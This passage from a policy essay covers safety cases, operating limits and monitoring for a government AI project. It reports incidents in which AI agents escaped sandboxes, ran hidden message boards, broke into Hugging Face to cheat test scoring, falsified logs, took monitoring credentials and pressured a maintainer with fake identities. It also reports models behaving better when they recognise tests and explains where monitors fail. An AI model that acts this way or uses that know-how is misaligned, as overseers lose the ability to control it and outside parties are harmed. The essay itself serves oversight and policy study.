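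The scheme leaves one long gap, because a pre-training run can last for months without a checkpoint. In December 2026, OpenAI proposed that companies should prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to exceed a set limit on its abilities. It would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A state project could measure perplexity throughout a run and stop for approval at a chosen value. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The comparison problem matters less to a project that measures only its own models, but the project could still underestimate what a model will be able to do after post-training.

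### How a safety case is built

In a safety case, a team makes a claim, argues for it, and provides evidence for each step of the argument. The team also states the argument's assumptions and explains what it will do if the claim turns out to be false. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, University of York, 2026) describes safety cases as "structured, defensible arguments" that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies the idea to development, including training, and takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk. The Board therefore has to decide which risks are unacceptable before a team can write its case.

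The table outlines a case for letting a model run code on an isolated cluster, a group of connected computers with no internet access. All the probabilities are illustrative.

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model can run code on this cluster for 30 days with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm outside it. |
| Argument | Serious harm requires the model to try to get out (1 in 10), the barriers to fail (1 in 50) and staff to stop it too late (1 in 20). Multiplied together, these give 1 in 10,000. |
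| Evidence | Records of the model's behaviour on earlier tasks; attempts by other strong models to break out of the cluster; drills in which staff respond to a staged escape. |
| Assumptions | The network matches its documentation. The models in the escape tests tried their hardest. A model that can get past the barriers is no better than any other at avoiding detection. |
| Emergency plan | Staff stop the model's output, disconnect the cluster, preserve the records and warn the Board and anyone outside who may be at risk. |

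The estimated risk is ten times lower than the limit, but this margin depends on the assumptions. A model clever enough to get past the barriers may also be good at hiding. If staff would stop such a model too late half the time, the risk rises to 1 in 1,000 and the claim fails. If an unknown fault in the network also raises the barriers' chance of failure to 1 in 5, the risk is 1 in 100.

The September escape at OpenAI happened because of this kind of fault. The company had a sensible way to look for other such faults. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that it has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet and escape its security boundaries. This is good evidence about the methods those models can find, but weaker evidence about a more capable model, which is usually the one the safety case concerns.

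The emergency plan also needs numbers. Business Today reports that in the September incident, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Under rules OpenAI announced in August, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The company has since built a control that stops further output from a research model within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家. If a project matched these figures and the review took the full 30 minutes, a model could keep running for about 46 minutes after a breach. The team would need to explain what the model could do in that time. A limit on outgoing data might prevent it from copying its weights, which are very large, but might not block a very short instruction that damages another computer.

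Hastings-Woodhouse bases the requirement for an emergency plan on nuclear practice. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission will not license a commercial power plant without plans to protect people on and off the site, even though the designer has shown that a serious accident is unlikely.

### The risk monitoring team

The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore proposes that a separate risk monitoring team produce its own report at each checkpoint. The report would estimate the probability of each serious outcome that could follow from going ahead, such as loss of control or large-scale misuse. It would also estimate the total risk of catastrophe, meaning serious damage to human well-being worldwide, and of existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential. The team would also forecast these risks several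 steps ahead, so the Board could learn of a danger before approving the run that would lead to it.

She bases this separation partly on a 1983 report by the National Research Council, which dealt mainly with hazardous chemicals. The council distinguished risk assessment, which describes a danger as accurately as possible, from risk management, which decides what to do about it. Whether to accept a 1 in 500 chance of disaster in return for a lead over China is a value judgement, and the people who make it may adjust the estimate to suit it. If outsiders suspect this, they will stop trusting the estimates.

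The council did not recommend giving the two jobs to separate staff, because it worried that the two groups would stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse does recommend separating them, because the stakes are higher and fear of a rival could distort the estimates. She would address the communication problem with frequent contact, such as weekly meetings between the risk, safety and compliance teams. The Board, project leaders and safety teams would continue to manage the risk.

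I think she is right to go further than the council, but separate staff would not be enough. A risk team that saw only the results the builders chose to share would reproduce their mistakes. It would need access to the models and enough computing power to run its own tests.

The team's estimates would be as rough as those behind any risk threshold. Hastings-Woodhouse expects estimates for the next stage of development to be more accurate than long-range ones, and suggests that the team might eventually use the project's own models as forecasters if the Board agrees. The project would then also need a safety case for relying on a model to judge how dangerous similar models are.

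### Tolerable accident frequencies

In the nuclear industry, a Board can compare such estimates with a numerical limit. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires designers to show that they expect less than one severe core accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. A country with 100 reactors exactly at that limit would have, on average, one such accident a century.

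Engineers can estimate this frequency because a reactor consists largely of pumps, valves and power supplies whose failure rates they can measure. They can then work out which combinations of failures would lead to a meltdown. Nobody can break an AI model down into parts with known failure rates, and each new model may behave differently from the last. Unlike a pump, a model might also look for ways around the safety system.

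Testing alone is a slow way to show that a model rarely fails. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a team needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. For a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the team needs about 30,000 such trials. The trials also have to resemble the situations in which a catastrophe might happen, many of which are too dangerous or too unfamiliar to stage.

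Even if the project could measure the risk at each checkpoint, it would still have to consider the total risk. Suppose the Board accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint, and the project builds five models with four checkpoints each. The chance of a catastrophe across those 20 checkpoints is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2 per cent. A reactor at the nuclear limit would take about 200 years to reach the same chance of a core accident, and a core accident would do far less damage than a global catastrophe.

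The example allows only one expansion of permissions per model. With ten per model, the project would pass 65 checkpoints and the total risk would be about 6.3 per cent. To keep the total risk across 20 checkpoints to 1 in 1,000, the Board would have to limit the risk at each to about 1 in 20,000. It would therefore make more sense for the Board to set a limit for the whole project first and then divide it among the checkpoints. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the limit might be stricter for an irreversible loss of control than for a concentration of power.

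### Whether anyone can write a safety case now

Hastings-Woodhouse concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the time. A year later, OpenAI was trying to write them for its own training runs. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because new behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

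The guidelines contain much of what a state project would need. Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers responsible for the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Other sections cover written dissent, the risks that remain after safeguards, and ways to return to an earlier version of the model. But everyone with a veto works for the company, and the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By November, OpenAI also required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release.

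The blogger thezvi considers the guidelines a great improvement on current practice but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. One of his worries is that they depend on listing the risks, so a team can address every danger on its list and still miss an important one that it didn't list.

Researchers have similar doubts about the method itself. Feakins and colleagues find significant limitations in existing work on AI safety cases and try to improve on it with a case study of deceptive models and weapons of mass destruction. *Safety Cases*, a UK AI Security Institute paper by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, argues that safety cases can help show decision-makers that a system is safe, but it also describes open questions about how to write and use them.

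A narrower effort shows where the difficulty lies. In November 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, agreed to place six people inside OpenAI for four months. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they will examine four claims:

- training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions
- strong tests do not provoke subversion
- models have not attempted it during internal use
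- monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it

Much of the rest depends on the last claim. If a model can hide its reasoning, a clean record from internal use may only mean that nobody noticed an attempt. To protect this evidence, OpenAI's guidelines call for keeping a model's step-by-step reasoning hidden from automated graders, so that training does not teach the model to disguise it.

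The assessors' access is also limited. They can publish what they learn from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they have independent proof. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that none of OpenAI's four outside assessors can read its internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

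### Models that recognise tests

Any safety case that relies on good behaviour in tests must assume that the model would behave the same way elsewhere. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 paper by Apollo Research and OpenAI, gives evidence against this assumption. It reports that special training cut the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent, but also that models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested. The improvement may therefore partly reflect better recognition of tests.

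By September 2026, OpenAI regarded this as a reason to hold up a training run. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines recommend that developers track how often models recognise tests and set levels at which the work cannot proceed.

Test results can be much weaker evidence of safety if the model recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of tests and always behaves well when it does. If a team runs 3,000 tests and sees no failures, only about 300 of them are informative. The team can then be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100, instead of 1 in 1,000.

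Bad results are still informative. OpenAI's tests found that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, and the company acted on the result. A project can therefore rely on tests more safely to reject a model than to approve one. For approval, it needs evidence the model cannot easily influence, such as the strength of the barriers around it. Hastings-Woodhouse mentions the more ambitious options of thoroughly understanding the model's internal workings and mathematically proving that it is safe, but neither is available for a frontier model.

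### Whether the standard is a ban in disguise

If nobody can write a convincing safety case for a very advanced model, a rule that requires one would prohibit the model. Supporters of a state project could fairly object that the rule amounts to a ban, and that Congress should debate a ban openly instead of leaving a technical Board to impose it. They could add that the same standard would not bind a foreign rival.

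Hastings-Woodhouse accepts most of the premise. She argues that the project should keep strictly to the standard because the stakes are so high, but that it may be possible to build the models before anyone can make watertight safety cases for them. She concludes that pauses will probably be necessary, and that the project should accept the delay, prepare for it, and use the time for research that could make better safety cases possible. She notes that Anthropic also recognised, in an earlier version of its safety policy, that evidence of safety might require scientific breakthroughs and that development might have to wait for them.

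Her standard differs from a ban in one practical respect, because each checkpoint covers a single step. A team might justify letting a model run code on an isolated cluster for 30 days long before it could justify connecting the same model to the internet. The Board could allow the first and refuse the second, and the project would learn from the work it was allowed to do. For the most dangerous steps, though, the objection is correct until the science improves.

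Companies have begun to accept delays for similar reasons. OpenAI says its new requirements slow model releases, and it stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days after the September escape. It also argues that fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without human direction, should not begin "unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. But the delays so far have lasted days or weeks. Hastings-Woodhouse does not estimate how long the necessary breakthroughs would take, so a government that adopted her standard would have to commit to a delay of unknown length.

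## Limits on what the system and its operators may do

A safety case is valid only while its assumptions are true. If the Board approves a model for work on an isolated cluster, someone has to keep the cluster isolated for as long as the model runs. Operating limits are the conditions on access, permissions, speed and use that must be met during that time. Nuclear engineers have the most developed system for writing such limits, and that system applies to AI better than nuclear accident statistics do.

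### How a reactor's limits work

Every operating licence for a US nuclear power plant contains technical specifications, which turn the assumptions in the plant's safety analysis into legal conditions. The governing rule, *Technical specifications* in the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.36), requires the plant to derive them from that analysis. The *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses for training, gives an example from a boiling-water reactor. If the safety analysis assumes that coolant pressure never exceeds 1,325 pounds per square inch, that pressure becomes the limit.

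This is a safety limit, which protects a physical barrier against the release of radioactivity. If the pressure exceeds it, the operators must shut down the reactor, notify the Commission and find the cause. They may not restart until the Commission agrees.

The plant must set its automatic devices to act early enough to keep the pressure below the safety limit. In a boiling-water reactor, high pressure triggers a rapid insertion of the control rods, which stops the chain reaction. If the rods fail to go in, a backup system switches off the pumps that recirculate water through the core.

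Limiting conditions for operation set the minimum equipment that must be working. Under the NRC's standard specifications for another reactor design, for example, operators have seven days to repair a failed pump. If they miss that deadline, they must stop the chain reaction within the next six hours and cool the reactor down within 36 hours of the same deadline. Surveillance requirements are the regular tests and inspections that show whether the equipment still works.

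The specifications also limit how much extra time operators can gain from further faults. If a second pump fails while the first is still out, the operators must follow a stricter general rule for situations that the specifications do not cover, and the first pump's seven-day deadline keeps running. The NRC also warns that a plant could run indefinitely without meeting the full condition by alternating between different faults, so it requires a limit on the total time.

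The US government applies similar rules to its own facilities. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Safety Management* (2020) covers sites that the department or its contractors run for work such as research, testing and the production of nuclear materials. The department wrote the rules after outside assessments by the National Academy of Sciences and a 1988 act of Congress, and finished issuing them in 2001. Under *10 C.F.R. Subpart B*, a contractor needs the department's approval before it uses or changes its operating limits, and must report any violation. The contractor may depart from the limits in an emergency if no permitted action would obviously protect people or the environment from imminent and significant harm.

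This is a useful precedent for a state project, with one weakness in that the Department of Energy approves the limits for its own facilities. By contrast, a private power plant needs a separate regulator's agreement to change its limits.

### An AI version

As an illustration, the table applies the same categories to a model that runs research code on an isolated cluster. The AI figures do not come from any published proposal.

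| Type of limit | At a reactor | In an AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | Coolant pressure stays below 1,325 pounds per square inch. | No more than 10 gigabytes of data leave the cluster in a day. If more does, the model stops until the Board allows a restart. |
| Automatic setting | The control rods go in before the pressure reaches the limit. | The gateway starts to close at 6 gigabytes, without waiting for a person. |
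| Limiting condition | Operators repair a failed pump within seven days or shut down. | Two independent monitors cover all work. If one fails, staff repair it within an hour or suspend the work. |
| Surveillance requirement | Staff regularly test pumps and instruments. | Before every run, staff attempt a harmless forbidden connection and check that the gateway blocks it. |
| Inventory limit | The reactor holds no more than a set amount of radioactive material. | No more than 500 copies of the model run at once. |
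| Administrative control | Each shift has a minimum crew. | Each shift has enough reviewers to check the model's work. |

The inventory limit comes from part 53 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which has its own requirements for technical specifications.

The automatic setting has to allow for the time the gateway takes to close. Suppose the connection carries 100 megabytes a second and the gateway takes 35 seconds to close, the same time OpenAI's control takes to stop a research model's output. Another 3.5 gigabytes could leave in that time, so the gateway has to start closing by the time 6.5 gigabytes have left to stay within the daily limit of 10 gigabytes. If the model's weights take up 2 terabytes, a thief who stayed just within that limit would need 200 days to remove them.

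The limits in the table apply to the model's surroundings because nobody can reliably limit its intentions. This makes the limits easier to check, since an inspector can count copies or measure outgoing data without trusting the model.

Deadlines for repairs would need to be much shorter than at a reactor. If AI systems did research 30 times as fast as people, they would do 30 weeks of work in the seven days that a reactor's operators have to repair a pump. The rule against alternating faults would also matter, because a project in a hurry could otherwise repair one monitor just as the other failed, and run for months without ever having both working.

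The Board would not want to approve every small change to these limits. Nuclear plants had the same problem. Because amending technical specifications is slow and expensive, many plants moved less important items into a separate manual, which they can change without the regulator's approval. A project could do the same, as long as the Board decided which limits the project could change by itself.

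### Network isolation and permissions

Hastings-Woodhouse recommends an air-gapped data centre, one with no connection to outside networks. This would probably limit the project to one site. Intelligence specialists told Harris and Harris that links between computers on separate campuses would be too vulnerable, even on dedicated cables.

Harris and Harris doubt that any barrier could last long against a superintelligence with its own goals, but they still want strong containment for earlier models. It could prevent a model from copying its weights outside, and catching a model trying would show staff that the danger was real. They also expect that the project might deliberately loosen containment, for example to let a model support offensive cyber operations. A state has more reason to do this than a company, because it may have started the project for such uses.

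Hastings-Woodhouse does not define the steps in which the Board would expand a model's permissions. One possible sequence is:

1. The model answers questions from staff and has no tools.
2. It runs code on an isolated cluster.
3. It reads the project's own code and research results.
4. It changes that code and starts experiments, including small training runs.
5. It acts on systems outside the project.

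The fourth step may deserve as much attention as the fifth, which looks the most dangerous. A mistake at the second step probably stays on the cluster, but at the fourth the model is helping to build its successor, and a flaw it introduces could survive long after the project has switched the model off.

The Board would also approve a list of research uses. Hastings-Woodhouse wants it to judge only whether a use is technically safe, and to leave strategy to others. She recognises that the two overlap. If officials wanted to forecast with the model, the Board could test how often the model's predictions were misleading. Those tests would not show whether a forecast might bring about the event it predicted, or how a rival would react to American forecasting abilities.

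A list of approved uses is harder to enforce than a network barrier. The same model, with the same permissions, can work on making AI safer or more capable, and some experiments do both. Reviewers would have to read the work to tell whether it was still within the list.

### How isolation failed in 2026

Models were already getting out of test environments before 2026. Harris and Harris describe a cybersecurity test of OpenAI's o1-preview in which the testers accidentally left part of the host machine exposed. The model found the opening unprompted and used it to get the answer.

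Later failures affected other people's computers. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. The earliest of these tests took place in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. One of the models produced harmful software that ran on 15 systems.

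On 20 September, an OpenAI model got past faulty network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Two months earlier, the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test.

At both companies, the barrier depended on people configuring it correctly. An air gap is safer because it does not rely on a filter to recognise every forbidden connection. It would not remove the problem completely, since the project would still have to bring in software and data and take out results. Staff would need to test each of those routes before every run, not just when they first set up the site.

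### A cap on AI research speed

Hastings-Woodhouse wants the Board to approve a plan for using models that do AI research. The plan would limit the models' authority and list safety research for them to pursue. She would also set a hard cap on how much they may speed up development, though she does not suggest a figure.

She argues that the cap is needed so that people can keep up. If AI made development 30 times faster, she reasons, reviewing the work could take 30 times as many hours or more. Suppose the project needs 1,000 hours of review a week at its normal pace, which is full-time work for 25 people. At 30 times the pace, it would need 750 people. If it could not find them, it would have to slow down or let work through without a proper review.

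The same calculation could set the cap. A project with 100 reviewers has 4,000 reviewer hours a week, enough for four times the normal pace. If ten of them left, the cap would fall to 3.6 times the normal pace. The cap would work like a limiting condition at a reactor, because the permitted speed would depend on how many reviewers were available.

Reviewers could check a sample of the results instead of reading everything. If they checked one result in ten, 75 people could keep up with a 30-fold speed-up. This would work well for common mistakes, but it would miss a single deliberate act of sabotage nine times out of ten. The project could also use AI systems as reviewers, but it would need evidence that they did not share the faults of the models they were checking.

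The work of reviewing could also grow faster than the pace of research, because AI systems may use methods that people find hard to follow, or run hundreds of failed experiments for each useful result.

#### Whether anyone can measure the speed-up

A cap also needs a reliable measure of speed. Anthropic published an index in September 2026 that comes fairly close. The company reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and that about 30,000 agents were working at once. Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings.

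The 26 per cent is the share of the work that Claude leads, not a measure of how much faster research goes. If this work would have taken people 26 per cent of the total time, and Claude now does it instantly while everything else takes as long as before, research would take 74 per cent of the original time. That would make it about 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher if Claude also helps with the other 74 per cent, or close to 1 if much of what it leads is extra work that nobody would otherwise have done.

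The same calculation shows why the share of work done by AI would make a poor alarm. If AI did half the work instantly, all the work would be finished twice as fast. At 90 per cent it would be finished 10 times as fast, and at 97 per cent about 33 times. The rise from 90 to 97 per cent would more than triple the speed, but a model's ratings might not be accurate enough to detect it.

Measuring the speed directly would mean giving similar tasks to teams with and without AI. This would be slow and expensive, and it would become harder as fewer researchers remembered how to work without AI. The project could also track how quickly its training methods improved. The compute needed for a given ability normally falls threefold each year, so at four times the normal pace the same fall would take three months. However, the project could measure this speed-up only after it had happened.

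The number of agents is much easier to check than their speed. If 30,000 agents worked around the clock, they would produce about five million hours of activity a week. Reviewing 1 per cent of that at normal speed would take about 1,260 full-time staff. A practical version of the cap would therefore limit things an inspector can count, such as the number of agents, the compute they use and the changes they make without human review. These limits would not cap speed directly, but together they would make a large speed-up harder to achieve unnoticed.

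Project leaders would have a strong reason to raise the cap. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that because AI can help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". A government that believed this and thought China was close behind would find it hard to limit its researchers to four times the normal pace.

### Limits on the people who use the model

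Harris and Harris worry that a sufficiently capable model could let one person at a computer launch a devastating cyberattack or propaganda campaign without anyone else knowing. They want controls on operators to become stricter as models improve, but admit that nobody has experience with such controls yet.

One of their suggestions is a digital chain of custody. They do not explain how it would work, but the term usually means a tamper-resistant record of who handled something and what they did with it. For an AI project, it could cover the weights, the training data and every instruction given to the model. A former Mossad cyber operative warned them that China or Russia could use access to the training data to hide a backdoor in an American model. A good record could help investigators find out who had changed the data and which models were affected, though it would not prevent the tampering.

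They also propose that nobody should use a highly persuasive model without supervision. To find out when this rule should apply, testers would use the project's models to try to convince some of the project's staff of a false but strategically important claim.

Supervision helps less if the supervisor reads the same persuasive answer from the model that the operator read. It might be safer for the supervisor to see only the request and what the operator did afterwards. The supervisor, not having read the model's reasons, could then ask why the operator wanted to send a file or change a setting.

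Checking the instructions themselves is harder. The operator of a nuclear weapon has very few choices, mainly where to aim and whether to launch, while an AI user can type anything. Harris and Harris assume that the project would want some way to validate instructions to its most dangerous models, but they leave open how it should do so.

For routine tasks, the project could allow only a fixed set of approved instructions. Research is less predictable, and harmful work can be split into requests that each look harmless. In a largely automated project, most instructions would come from other AI agents, so a rule that covered only instructions from humans would miss most of them.

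### Rules that already apply to governments

Governments already have some rules for their own use of AI. These rules apply more to particular uses than to building a new model, and they leave national security agencies a good deal of freedom.

The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, requires civilian agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and provide human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements for a particular use if following them would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, which would probably include most of a government project to develop general AI.

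The Biden administration wrote a separate framework for AI in national security systems in October 2024. It prohibits some uses, such as removing human control over a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and sets minimum safeguards for other high-impact uses. Chief AI officers can waive the safeguards. Because the framework is a presidential policy, a later president can withdraw it without asking Congress.

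Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

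Under the American rules, the official who can grant a waiver works for the organisation that wants to use the system. The civilian nuclear rules avoid this weakness. If a power plant exceeds a safety limit, its operator needs permission from an outside regulator to restart it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A private supplier can set limits of its own. In early 2026, Anthropic tried to keep the Defense Department from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose. It threatened to use the Defense Production Act and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic went to court, and the rulings up to April were preliminary.

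Both sides had a reasonable argument. Elected governments usually decide how their armed forces use equipment, and a company's managers have no democratic mandate to overrule them. But "any lawful purpose" is a weak limit where the law does not yet address what AI can do.

The dispute was possible only because the department was buying the model from someone else. A government that built its own model would have no supplier to object to how the model was used. If Congress wanted to rule out particular uses, it would have to prohibit them in the law that created the project and give the power to waive those prohibitions to someone outside the project.

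## Monitoring behaviour and reporting alarms

An operating limit does little good if nobody notices when a model breaks it. Software can enforce a few limits automatically, for example by closing a gateway at a set volume of data. For the rest, the project needs a way to report what the model does to someone with the power to stop it. Software logs the model's actions, and an automated reviewer scores the log. A person then examines anything with a bad score and, if the danger looks real, tells the project's leaders, its auditors and the risk monitoring team.

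A chain like this failed at OpenAI over several weeks in 2026, and the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. Two reports from August describe the incident almost day by day. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers the company's systems and response. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the agents' actions and reasoning.

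### The Hugging Face incident

In July the agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access, and had no approved way to contact the others. But they all fetched software from the same internal store, and agents in earlier training runs had discovered that they could leave messages there.

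| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | One agent left a note in the store asking for a missing file. Others found such notes and added their own. | OpenAI describes no response. |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the store. | Around this time, an internal team saw the messages and some of the forbidden internet use. |
| 27 June | Agents scanned the internal network, which set off a security alert. | Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board. On-call staff advised that the test could continue. |
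| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by agents crashed the store. | Responders found that agents had gained administrator control. They rebuilt the store, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. |
| 8–13 July | Agents set up a new message board, reached the internet again and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face. | OpenAI did not detect the attack. |
| 19–20 July | Agents attacked OpenAI's own systems, which set off another alert. | Staff stopped the test and then linked it to a break-in that Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July. |

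METR found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the July message board, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring software worked, so they could cheat it. According to Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, the agents had developed a cheat for the whole test within four hours. A daily review would have come too late to prevent that.

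Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. The June alert came 14 days before the break-in, so the company had enough time to prevent it.

### Logging the action

A useful log records which agent acted, when, with what permission and with what result. It should include the model's written reasoning if there is any. The project also has to keep a copy of the log that no agent can change.

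OpenAI's logs fell short on several of these points. Many agents shared a login for the software store, which made them harder to tell apart. The transcripts that METR received had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI recovered. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity. METR believes it had records of a little over 90 per cent of what the agents did on the message board.

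METR estimates that agents falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, but OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. The two statements may refer to different copies of the record. If so, this is a reason to keep a copy that agents cannot reach.

The alarm system needs the same protection. On 19 July, agents obtained login details for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A state project could send its logs over a one-way link to a separate network run by the auditors. Neither the AI nor its builders could then edit those logs, which matters if the builders are under investigation.

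### What an automated reviewer can watch

People cannot read everything that thousands of agents do, so software has to select what people review. This software may be a set of fixed rules or another AI model. The table compares the main things it could monitor.

| What it watches | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Single actions | A forbidden command or connection, which it may be able to block in time | Harm that builds up through steps that each look acceptable |
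| Sequences of actions | An agent that is gradually leaving its task or working around a restriction | Harm that several agents divide between them; the pattern may also become clear too late |
| Written reasoning | A plan, before the agent carries it out | Anything the model does not write down |
| Traffic between agents | Agents coordinating or sharing passwords | Channels that nobody knows about |
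| Computing use | Extra copies of the model, unapproved training runs or unusual loads | A single command that needs almost no computation |

The alerts at OpenAI came from general security tools and a crashed service, not from software that tracked what the agents were trying to do. The same was true in an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

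AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. Staff deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert harmful code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

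This behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on 28 July, when its network monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity service. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert and stopped every run within an hour, but the exercise had no live monitoring. A rule against internet connections would not have helped, because the agents had permission to make them.

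#### Sequences of actions

OpenAI had already found that checks on single actions were inadequate for a model that could work on one task for days. In one case, staff told the model to post its results only on Slack, but the public instructions for the task said to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a flaw in its sandbox, found one and posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had stopped trying when the sandbox blocked them.

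OpenAI then built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. To test it, the company replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be minor. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because OpenAI gives no detection rate, it designed the safeguards in response to incidents like these, and the model may not have misbehaved in the same way during a replay.

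When the monitor pauses a session, the user decides whether it should continue, and the user usually wants the task finished. In a state project, someone outside the team should make this decision for any serious alert.

#### Traffic between agents

A monitor for messages between agents has to cover the channels they actually use. OpenAI had given its agents an official tool for working together, but in this case they used a software store. After the company rebuilt the store in July, the agents had a new message board running within about two days.

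The monitor has to judge what messages contain, because counting them would not have been enough. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model that did most of the damage. The rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level during the run, but the rate of serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have, rose sharply.

#### Computing use

A sealed site makes it easier to check for unapproved computing, because the project knows how many chips it has. Suppose 10,000 chips run all day, which gives 240,000 chip-hours, and approved jobs account for 235,000. Someone then has to explain the remaining 5,000, enough to keep about 208 chips busy all day. Staff can do this check without understanding the model's behaviour, but it would miss an agent that did something harmful during an approved job.

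### Whether people can still read the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents wrote very openly about cheating in theirs. OpenAI had been monitoring the reasoning of agents that wrote code for its staff, but had paid less attention to research tests such as ExploitGym. It says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, although OpenAI improved the monitor after studying this incident. An earlier warning would also have achieved nothing if staff had responded to it as they did to the one in June.

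Reasoning has since become weaker evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra in September, states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. The model's documentation calls the drop in monitorability a "substantial decrease", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra sometimes succeeded in tests where OpenAI told it to avoid detection, so a project has to assume that capable models can evade their monitors.

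OpenAI also reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI considers Astra better aligned, and other tests support that view. But if the flags depended partly on the models' written reasoning, some of the drop could be because Astra's reasoning revealed less. To separate the two explanations, a project would need to compare what each model did, using evidence such as network records and changed files.

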